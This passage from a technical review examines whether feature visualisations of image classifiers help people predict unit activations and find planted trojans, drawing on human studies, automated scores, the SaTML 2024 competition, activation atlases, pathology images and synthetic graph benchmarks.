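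Two of the researchers, who knew the design thoroughly, did the task and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points. This suggests that the task itself limits accuracy. Some units had no recognisable pattern in either the references or the queries. The gap in activation between the two versions varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was large. A square of fixed size can cover two features at once or only part of one. With so little room for accuracy to vary, a difference between kinds of visualisation would be hard to detect, so the experiment is better evidence that synthetic images have no large advantage than that all the kinds of reference are equally good.

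### Newer visualisations

Both studies used the synthesis method from 2017. The research group repeated the main comparison with natural exemplars in an online experiment, using a subset of the original units, and got the same result. MACO and VITAL came later, and their developers ran their own studies with people.

The MACO study, which *Sparks of Explainability* also presents, used the occlusion task. Participants saw images from the older Fourier method, MACO images with or without the mask, or no visualisation. The Fourier images made no significant difference compared with no visualisation, and the significant differences between conditions all involved MACO. This supports the argument in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* that poor images had held the technique back. No condition used natural exemplars, so the study doesn't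 show whether MACO images help more than photographs.

It also covered newer networks, and found the vision transformer the hardest to interpret. In the statistical model, the coefficients for ResNet50 and VGG16 were 0.49 and 0.35 higher than the transformer's. If these are differences in log-odds, as is usual for right-or-wrong answers, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for the transformer.

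In the main study for *VITAL*, 58 people completed three kinds of task comparing its images with MACO's. The tasks included relating a visualisation of an inner neuron to photographs that activate it, and describing a class visualisation in their own words. Participants found VITAL's images easier to interpret. However, these tasks mainly measure plausibility. A picture only has to resemble the class for people to name it correctly, so a faithful picture of the horse classifier's watermark would fail here, as it would in a transfer test. Similarly, a picture that reproduces everything the activating photographs share, including features the neuron ignores, will match them well. A second study, closer to the earlier forced-choice design, tests prediction more directly.

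### Nine models and harder pairs

In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, applied the two-photograph design to nine image models. They had two reasons to expect larger or newer models to be easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a wider network has more units, so each unit is less likely to respond to several unrelated things.

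More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks. The experiment covered 767 units, most of them seen by about 30 people each. With natural exemplars, average accuracy was around 80% for every model, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a model almost a decade old. Two of the newest designs, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, did worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not make models easier to interpret overall.

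Natural exemplars were also more helpful than synthetic images in every model, including a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Such training should reduce the speckle that unconstrained searches exploit. Synthetic images were considerably more helpful for this network than for the ordinary ResNet-50, but still less helpful than photographs. The 2020 result therefore holds well beyond the network where it was first found, although only for the older style of synthesis.

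All these accuracies come from the easiest possible queries, the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. The researchers repeated the test on two models with photographs that activated the unit less strongly. Accuracy with natural exemplars fell sharply even when the query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic references, people's accuracy on the harder queries for ResNet-50 was close to chance.

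The harder queries might have tested a different part of the unit's behaviour. If a unit responded very strongly to one kind of object and moderately to another, the references that activated it most would be of little use for predicting moderate activations, however well people understood them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes the possibility less likely but does not rule it out, since two kinds of object can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

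The usual test, which uses extreme queries, provides little evidence about ordinary inputs. Nearly every photograph that a network processes activates a given unit below its 99th percentile, and moderate activations still affect the output. Units that people found easy with extreme queries were not reliably easy with harder, moderate queries, so the extreme test can't simply replace the moderate one.

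### Answering by elimination

Another problem is that the weakly activating references can reveal the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which those references show corn. One query also shows corn, so the participant can infer that the other is the right answer without any idea of what the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they reran the 2023 design for two of its models and replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range (the 25,000th of 50,000). These should contain almost no information about what activates the unit, but accuracy was still above 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right 60.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, accuracy was 53.6% (51.3% to 55.9%).

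In the original study, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But this depends on the correction used, because the formula for $k$ gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. It is safer to conclude that differences of a few points between models in this design do not show which one people understand better.

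The large gaps between natural and synthetic references probably hold despite this criticism, because both kinds of reference explained units in the same networks. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, natural exemplars also outperformed synthetic images when participants saw only strongly activating images, which do not allow this kind of elimination.

Colin and colleagues replace the forced choice with two tasks. Participants either click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph, or describe the feature in a sentence. The features are directions that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. Usable data came from 377 people. A click's score comes from a heatmap of where the feature responds, scaled so that 50 is the average response across the image.

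A transformer trained in the traditional way on labelled photographs had the highest median score for clicks, 86. The four *foundation models*, trained on larger collections for general use, scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other vision tasks did not predict how easy a model was to interpret. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result agrees with the 2023 study's finding that more capable models are not automatically easier to understand.

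Confidence was a poor guide to performance. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the lowest agreement between participants' descriptions. Greater confidence had accompanied greater accuracy in the 2020 experiment, but the DINOv2 result suggests that confidence is not a substitute for a prediction test.

Participants can't answer a clicking task by elimination, but someone who saw no explanation might still score above 50 by clicking on the main object, much as the main-object rule did well in the occlusion task. The study also can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because every participant saw a MACO visualisation, nine photographs and their heatmaps together.

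### An automated score

Human experiments are expensive. Testing all of the roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participant with a calculation that compares the queries with the references.

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating references, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating queries. A program called DreamSim, which its developers tuned to match human judgements of similarity, compares each query with each reference. The average similarity between a query $q$ and a set $E$ is $s(q,E)$. For each query, the method computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

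$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-).$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how confident the answers are. The *machine interpretability score* is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries for the same unit.

If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.28 and 0.40, then $\Delta_+ = 0.20$ and $\Delta_- = -0.12$, a difference of 0.32. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$, but multiplying the difference by this value would make $p$ only 0.51. With that multiplier, $p$ could never exceed 0.66 for any similarities between −1 and 1, although the reported scores reach 0.99. Presumably $\alpha$ is a divisor, which would make $p$ 0.88 in this example.

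The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units from the 2023 dataset. Across individual units, the correlation between the machine score and human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that they estimated was possible given the noise in the human data. Across the averages for different models and experimental conditions, the correlation was 0.98.

They then tested the score on new units. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged about 0.6. A further 236 people did the task for these units. Human accuracy was highest for the high-scoring units, lowest for the low-scoring units, and in between for random units, as expected from the scores. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the old data, because the researchers made their prediction before collecting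 the answers.

The score predicts how often people will choose the right photograph, which is not the same as how well they understand the unit. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big].$$

Only the first bracket uses the strongly activating references. In the example, it contributes 0.22 and the second contributes 0.10. If both queries were equally similar to the strong references, the first bracket would be zero, but a large second bracket could still produce a high score, as in the elimination strategy from the corn example. A program that copies human answers will also copy the shortcuts people used to reach them. It also cannot determine that a unit responds to dumbbells and not arms when both appear in the same photographs.

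The researchers used the automated score to compare 835 models and more than 70 million units. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Much of the variation between models came from units that scored close to chance. This is the broadest retest of the 2023 result, and it supports that result, or an even stronger version of it. However, it provides little evidence about synthetic images because it used natural exemplars as references.

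The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through its training. Even before training, its units scored above chance, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then declined, perhaps because the network replaced simple detectors with more complex ones. "Responds to blue" may be an accurate description of a unit with random weights, and people may predict that unit well, even though the network has learned nothing. Prediction tests therefore need the random-weights control too. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network in a related experiment, where participants see a cluster of 24 photographs and choose which of two other clusters matches it.

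### A language model as judge

Recent AI models can look at the references and answer the question themselves. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge explanations of sparse-autoencoder features in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

Their queries are harder to answer correctly without understanding the feature. The two photographs in each pair must be more alike, according to the transformer's own representation, than 99% of random pairs, but only one of them can activate the feature strongly. For example, a pair might show two very similar birds that differ mainly in tail colour, so knowing only that the feature has something to do with birds would not help a judge choose between them. The pairs therefore avoid the easy contrasts of earlier studies and partly address the problem of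 correlated features.

The explanations include a new kind of synthesised image as well as photographs. The method takes a photograph that activates the feature, raises or lowers the feature in the transformer's internal representation, and uses a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Comparing the raised and lowered versions should show what the feature adds. Photographs suggested that one feature concerned birds' tails, but left open whether it responded to their pose, prominence or colour. Raising the feature turned the tail white.

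The table gives the judge's accuracy for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet. Each figure is a percentage based on 1,000 features with five pairs each.

| What the judge received | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence written from strongly activating photographs | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same photographs and reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
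| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Both sets of photographs and reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 |

On NABirds, adding reconstructions to the strongly activating photographs raised accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 6.7 points for adding weakly activating photographs. When both sets of photographs were already present, reconstructions improved accuracy by at most 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and transformer, the exception being DINOv3 on ImageNet. So adding synthesised images to natural exemplars can improve accuracy slightly, at least for fine distinctions. The comparison lacks a condition with no explanation, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from general knowledge about photographs.

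A smaller experiment on 200 NABirds features tested whether reconstructions lead to better descriptions. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a sentence about each feature, then predicted activations from the sentence alone. Adding reconstructions to both sets of photographs did not measurably improve the sentences, which gave an accuracy of 67.3% without them and 67.1% with them. When the judge saw the images themselves, the reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. They may have shown something that is hard to express in one sentence, or the judge may have compared the appearance of the images without identifying the feature. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

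There is also direct evidence that many reconstructions do not show what they should. When Gu and colleagues fed the finished pictures back into the transformer and measured the feature again, it had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. With random changes, the figure would presumably be about half. Some of the judge's references must therefore have shown side effects of the decoder. Repeating the prediction test with only the reconstructions that moved the feature correctly would show whether these errors are reducing the gain, or whether more of the gain comes from pictures that look informative for other reasons.

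## Planted and discovered defects in image models

In the experiments with people and machine judges, nobody knew for certain what a unit detected, so researchers could only test whether an explanation helped someone predict its activation. When a defect is planted, researchers know the correct answer and can check the explanation against it. For example, someone might deliberately make a classifier label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", then show a person a visualisation of the "cicada" output. The explanation succeeds if the person can name the fork from the picture.

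Security researchers call such a fault a *trojan*, and the feature that sets it off a *trigger*. Adding the fork changes the prediction, so the known answer is about cause and effect. The trojan also resembles the faults that auditors worry about most, because a test set without forks would not reveal it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark from 12 triggers of three types in a ResNet-50. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 2.9 percentage points lower than before the triggers were planted.

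| Type | What sets off the wrong prediction | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into a photograph | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of the whole image | Piggy bank in jellybean style → ruler | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph. The rest worked only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. These class-specific triggers represent faults that depend on a combination of features.

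### Nine methods and a thousand participants

Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of synthesising or finding a trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two of these maximised the output for the wrong class, and two maximised the ten neurons in the previous layer that most increased this output. In each pair, one method searched over the waves that make up an image (the Fourier method), and the other searched over the weights of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (a CPPN).

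The others came from research on attacks. TABOR reconstructs a trigger under penalties on its size. An *adversarial patch* is a small picture optimised to cause the wrong prediction when pasted into many different photographs. *Robust feature-level adversaries* (RFLA) are similar, but an image generator produces the patch, so it tends to look like an object. One version adjusts the generator's internal activations to make a single patch, and another retrains the generator to produce many. SNAFUE starts from synthetic patches of this kind, searches a large collection of natural images for those the network represents most similarly, and keeps the ones that work best as patches.

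Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger and kept the ten with the best scores. Ten groups of 100 people then tried to pick out each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all the methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the triggers of each type.

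| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, single patches | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
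| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method scored 47%. If its pictures revealed the answer in a share $k$ of cases and people guessed in the rest, $k$ would be about 0.39. Showing people all nine methods together raised the score by two points, which was not significant.

The two searches on the class output differed only in how they built the image, but the Fourier method scored 12% and the other scored 37%. For the smiley emoji, the scores were 12% and 97%. Both searched the same network, so the Fourier method's failure doesn't show that the network lacked the information. Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that pictures of individual neurons include features unrelated to it.

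The natural features were the weakest triggers but the easiest to identify. The styles worked nearly every time, but nobody could reliably identify them, so a strong effect on the prediction doesn't mean people can find its cause. An image generator that draws objects well has an advantage with forks and sandwiches, but less of one with a texture that fills the frame. The survey may also have contributed to the difference, because the options for natural features were words and the options for patches and styles were images.

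### What the failures looked like

TABOR had the highest score for styles, at 27%, although its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the alternatives. A forced choice can therefore make a useless picture look mildly informative. A control group that saw no pictures would have shown how much the options themselves influenced people's answers.

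Some scores were far below chance. Only 1% of people identified the fork from the retrained generator's pictures, compared with 98% for single RFLA patches. If 100 people guessed at random, a result that low would occur about once in 40,000 surveys. Most likely the pictures resembled one of the wrong options. Misleading pictures are worse than noise because they leave people with a false belief about the network. The same generator scored 100% for the sandwich, so its score on one trigger was a poor predictor of its score on another.

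Some of the inner-neuron searches failed more visibly, returning plain grey images. In separate tests on a ResNet-18, SNAFUE sometimes returned photographs with nothing obvious in common, and sometimes photographs with too much in common. The photographs that made the network mistake one breed of brown dog for another shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered.

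For comparison, Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Most were barely better than a simple edge detector, but one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat it. The synthesis methods had to work without such photographs, so even a score below 50% is an achievement.

A faithful picture can also get a low score. The faulty network still recognises real cicadas, so a picture of a cicada correctly shows one of the patterns the network has learned for that class. The picture fails the benchmark because it omits the other pattern. Activation maximisation makes this omission likely because it favours whichever pattern raises the activation most.

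### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how other researchers did on the same benchmark. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record. The report attributes this record to the best method, but it came from the group that saw all nine methods. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers, all natural features, using any method.

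Four new methods entered:

- *Prototype Generation* synthesises whole images with deliberately weak priors, to avoid artefacts that look sensible. It also rewards variety among the images.
- *FEUD* synthesises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, then uses a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.
- *RFLA-Gen2* retrains an image generator to draw patches, as one of the original methods did, and also compares the faulty network's predictions with those of a normal one.
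- *TextCAVs* produces no images. It takes a list of words, measures how strongly each concept would affect the class score, and ranks the words by how much this differs from the effect in a normal network.

According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, RFLA-Gen2 came first in the test with human participants and set a record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. The table shows the guesses for the secret triggers, including those from an entrant who used SNAFUE.

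| Wrong class | Trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Flowerpot | Potted plant |

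These results are encouraging because naming a trigger without a list of options is harder than choosing from eight. However, the entrants were specialists who could keep experimenting, while the survey participants had only ten pictures or captions. This may explain why Prototype Generation found three of the four secret triggers but came last in the survey. TextCAVs found all four, so finding them did not require synthesised images.

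The wrong answers are also informative. Boxing gloves and punching bags often appear in the same photographs, so a normal network could easily learn to associate them. The guess may have correctly described something the network had learned, even though the organisers had not planted it.

Several entries dealt with this problem by removing what they expected a normal network to have learned. Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score hid the triggers behind stronger, legitimate features, and changed its objective. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalise patches that resemble the wrong class, and RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs compare the faulty network with a normal one. Such comparisons work well for planted defects but may fail for ordinary ones. If photographs of dumbbells nearly always include arms, two networks trained on them will probably both associate arms with dumbbells, so comparing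 the networks will not reveal the defect.

### Do the results apply to ordinary defects?

Casper and colleagues caution that networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, which could make these associations much easier to find than faults in real models. The competition report describes the benchmark as a basic sanity check for the same reason. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether failing the benchmark shows that a tool has no value.

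The participants also knew more than an auditor would. They knew which class was affected, that it had a trigger, and that the trigger was one of eight options. None of the questions concerned a healthy class, so the benchmark didn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 classes have a serious defect, and an auditor using visualisations flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. The auditor would report 8 real defects and 99 false ones.

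Unlike many ordinary defects, the triggers were easy to name and had nothing to do with the class they affected. A fork in a picture of a cicada is obviously strange, but snow in a picture of a dog sled looks normal, so a viewer might see it without recognising it as a defect. ImageNet classifiers are also known to rely on textures and backgrounds, which resemble the style triggers more than the object triggers that people could identify.

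Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without planted triggers. They searched for natural patches that would make the network confuse each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes it already confused most with that class. Of the 50,000 patches they selected, 6.9% produced the intended error in at least half of the test images, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from real photographs of the wrong class. The method had much less success with unrelated classes. Only one of 1,000 patches meant to make clothing look like traffic-related objects worked in at least half of the images. The method therefore does find faults that arise in ordinary training, though mostly between classes that are already similar.

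### Defects, regularities and artefacts

When nobody planted a defect, an unexpected feature in a picture can have several explanations. To help separate them, researchers can check whether the feature is common in the training photographs of that class and whether changing it in real photographs changes the model's predictions.

| | Changing the feature changes predictions | Changing the feature has little effect |
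|---|---|---|
| **Common in photographs of the class** | The network relies on a regularity in the data | The picture repeats a regularity that hardly matters to the network |
| **Rare in photographs of the class** | The network confuses two different features | The feature is probably an artefact of the search |

Casper and colleagues found two kinds of possible defect. Pasting young children into pictures of bicycles built for two made the network classify them as tricycles, presumably because children often ride tricycles in the training photographs. Black and white birds made it predict "killer whale", more likely because it confused similar-looking patterns. More representative photographs might fix the first defect but not necessarily the second.

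Relying on a regularity isn't always a defect. Water is useful evidence for a boat, and relying on it causes errors only when the boat is on land or something else is in the water. Whether these errors matter depends on where people will use the network.

### Dumbbells with arms

The dumbbell pictures belong in the top row of the table, because people usually photograph dumbbells while someone is lifting them. We can't tell which column the pictures belong in without a verification test from Mordvintsev and colleagues.

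The arms are unlikely to have come from the prior used in the search, which made neighbouring pixels similar and contained no information about arms. They must therefore reflect something in the network's weights. We could not conclude this if a modern image generator had drawn them.

A tester could measure how much the arms matter by removing them from real photographs of dumbbells and adding them to photographs of other gym equipment. If removing arms rarely changed the prediction and adding them rarely produced "dumbbell", the synthesised pictures would have revealed a regularity in the data rather than a serious defect in the network. Until someone runs this test, the defect remains a hypothesis.

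### Baseballs, whales and sharks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tested what they inferred from their pictures. An *activation atlas* is a map of feature visualisations. To make one for Inception-V1, they ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each photograph. An algorithm then arranged these sets of activations on a plane so that similar ones were close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image to match each average.

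They also estimated how much each set of activations $h$ contributes to the score for a class $c$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h\,\mathrm{score}_c.$$

The product is only an approximation, but a reader can compare it for two classes to see which pictures in the atlas favour one class over the other.

In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled both a shark's mouth and the stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues guessed that the network used the same detector for white teeth against pink gums and for red stitches on white leather. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the prediction changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the prediction changed to "baseball".

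Two other comparisons led to similar tests. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the researchers found something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba diver side that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". Adding a similar object to a snorkelling photograph had much the same effect as the baseball. In the comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", a picture resembling noodles appeared on the wok side. Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect, as the picture's position nearer the middle of the map had suggested.

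They then tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs for each class. The patches produced the predicted error in about two in five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each one. A pasted object can also change a prediction by covering something important, so they included patches of random noise for comparison.

These results make it very unlikely that the features were artefacts of the synthesis. The noodles probably belong in the top left of the table of explanations, because Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans. The baseball belongs in the bottom left, because photographs of sharks rarely include one.

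The tests support the prediction better than they support the explanation behind it. They show that pasting in a baseball can make this network classify a whale as a shark, but not that the stitching is responsible. A tester could check this by comparing an ordinary baseball with one whose stitches had been painted white. Carter and colleagues chose their examples after exploring the atlas, tested one network, and used photographs from its training set. They note that many comparisons reveal no such patch.

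Casper and colleagues later addressed some of these concerns with a replication. They used SNAFUE to search a ResNet-18 automatically for nine known errors of this type, including three from the activation atlas study. They found effective natural patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches resembled the original ones. The errors therefore do not depend on Inception-V1 or on who picked the examples.

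An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it would probably miss a planted trigger that none of them contained. Direct activation maximisation does not have this limitation.

### Written reports of bias

A language model can automatically interpret synthesised images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, a diffusion model draws the image it describes, and the classifier scores the image. The search adjusts the prompt until the images strongly activate the chosen class. To report on bias, DEXTER generates 50 images, then GPT-4o mini captions them and summarises the patterns it finds in the captions.

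One of their experiments used a known bias. They trained classifiers to distinguish faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties. One version of the training data had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, while the other had a balance of sexes. A good report should mention gender for the classifier trained on the biased data but not for the one trained on the balanced data.

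People who knew about the bias in each dataset rated the reports for accuracy and clarity. The average ratings for the two age groups were 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced one. But the raters did not know what the classifier had learned from the data, so their ratings measure how plausible the reports were. A classifier trained on biased data might still rely mainly on wrinkles and grey hair. A report that gave gender as the cause would then be wrong, but would probably still be rated highly.

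Carnemolla and colleagues also compared each report with one that the same language model wrote from the training photographs. Textual similarity scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. This comparison has the same weakness, because a match shows that the report describes a regularity in the training data, but not that the classifier uses it. Any two reports about faces and age might also be fairly similar. Comparing the report on the biased classifier with one written from the balanced photographs would show how much of the similarity was due to the bias.

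To check the reports, they added the most prominent visual cue from each one to the prompt. The new images activated the class more strongly, which is evidence that the language model had not simply invented the cue. However, the diffusion model generated these images too, and adding a word to its prompt can change much more than one feature. Editing real photographs would be more convincing. For the age classifiers, a tester could simply compare error rates for men and women within each age group.

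Carnemolla and colleagues also tested DEXTER on a dataset of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. Ordinary training produced a classifier for blond hair with an average accuracy of 94.9%, but only 47.7% in its worst group. They used DEXTER's words to divide the photographs into groups, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the group where it did worst. Accuracy in that group rose to 91.3%, about the same as the 90.0% achieved with the correct group labels, while average accuracy fell to 91.7%. The words must therefore have picked out groups that mattered for real photographs, although a word can do this without naming the exact feature the classifier relied on.

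The diffusion model's contribution also needs checking, because a prompt containing only the class name was often enough to activate the class in a test on 30 ImageNet classes. For classes that depended mainly on relevant features, the classifier recognised 86% of images made from the class name and 88% of those made from DEXTER's prompts. For classes that depended on irrelevant features, the figures were 43% and 63%. The search therefore added 2 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second, where an auditor would want help.

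One discovered defect concerns the "dog sled" class in a robust version of ResNet-50. DEXTER visualised the five most active features for this class, and none of the images included a sled. People who had previously examined these features in real photographs had also classed them as irrelevant. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is an artefact of the visualisation, but it doesn't show how the network would classify a sled without the usual surroundings.

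### Tissue under the microscope

Medical images are harder to evaluate because only specialists can say whether a picture shows the intended pattern. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. They added a simple classifier for nine types of tissue from bowel cancer patients, and others for up to eleven types of cancer. They then synthesised images for each class by activation maximisation, and four pathologists labelled these along with real images.

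The pathologists could recognise the tissue in many of the pictures, such as the large empty spaces of fat, dense groups of immune cells and the crowded glands of a tumour. They had more trouble telling connective tissue from muscle, which look similar in real samples too. The pictures of gland-forming cancers from different organs also looked alike.

The study measured agreement between the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa,

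$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the proportion of pairs of pathologists who give the same label and $P_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. For the nine tissue types, $\kappa$ was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on synthesised ones. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, this would mean that two of them agreed about 78% of the time on real images and 39% on synthesised ones. For activation atlases, agreement ranged from 0.82 for broad groups in a five-cancer task to 0.11 for individual cancers in the eleven-cancer task.

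Gustav and colleagues observe that the pictures were least clear where pathologists also disagreed about real images. They conclude that the ambiguity comes from the difficulty of the classes, not from artefacts of the visualisation. This may explain why some classes did worse than others, but it can't explain the drop from 0.75 to 0.31, because the tissue types were the same in both cases. The synthesised images must have lost something that pathologists use, or added something that confused them.

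The classifier performed well on all the datasets. If it can tell two cancers apart but specialists can't do the same with its pictures of them, the pictures probably don't show the difference it relies on. That difference could be a real sign of disease that pathologists have overlooked, and Gustav and colleagues hope such pictures might eventually reveal one. It could also be a regularity in the data, such as a slight difference in staining between hospitals. They standardised the colours of the bowel tissue images but not those of the images of different cancers, so staining is a plausible explanation.

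They state that they measured agreement between experts, not causal faithfulness, so they did not run a verification test. A tester could first recolour real images of one cancer to match the staining of another and check whether the classifier's output changes, then alter the shapes of the glands while keeping the colours the same.

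## Graph classifiers trained on known patterns

Even specialists cannot say exactly what pattern should separate two cancers under a microscope. Graph researchers can avoid this problem by generating their own data. If a program attaches a house-shaped subgraph to the graphs in only one class, researchers know what separates the classes and can compare an explanation graph with that pattern. However, the classifier may have learned a different pattern that also separates the classes. To find out, researchers need graphs on which the intended pattern and its rivals lead to different predictions.

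### The datasets

Yuan and colleagues built the Is_Acyclic dataset to test XGNN, and Wang and Shen built Cyclicity, Motif and Shape to test GNNInterpreter. Both teams also used MUTAG, a standard collection of real molecules. The accuracies in the table are for the classifiers Wang and Shen trained.

| Dataset | Classes | Average number of nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is_Acyclic | Contains a ring; contains no ring | 28 | 100% |
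| Cyclicity | Ring of red edges; ring of green edges; neither | 53 | 99.2% |
| Motif | House; House-X; Complete-4; Complete-5; none of these | 57 | 99.6% |
| Shape | Lollipop; wheel; grid; star; none of these | 30 | 97.3% |
| MUTAG | Causes mutations in bacteria; harmless | 18 | 94.7% |

Complete-4 and Complete-5 are groups of four or five nodes in which every pair shares an edge. A lollipop is a larger group of this kind with a chain of nodes attached, and a wheel is a ring whose nodes all connect to a central node.

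Near misses and noise make the synthetic datasets harder to classify than they look. In Motif, the program joins a coloured motif by one edge to a base graph with randomly coloured nodes. Graphs in the "none of these" class also get a motif, but with one edge missing, so a classifier can't succeed just by detecting a dense attachment. In Cyclicity, the "neither" class is called Acyclic, although many of its graphs contain a ring with a single edge of the wrong colour. In Shape, the program adds up to 20% extra edges at random, so the training data contain few perfect wheels or grids.

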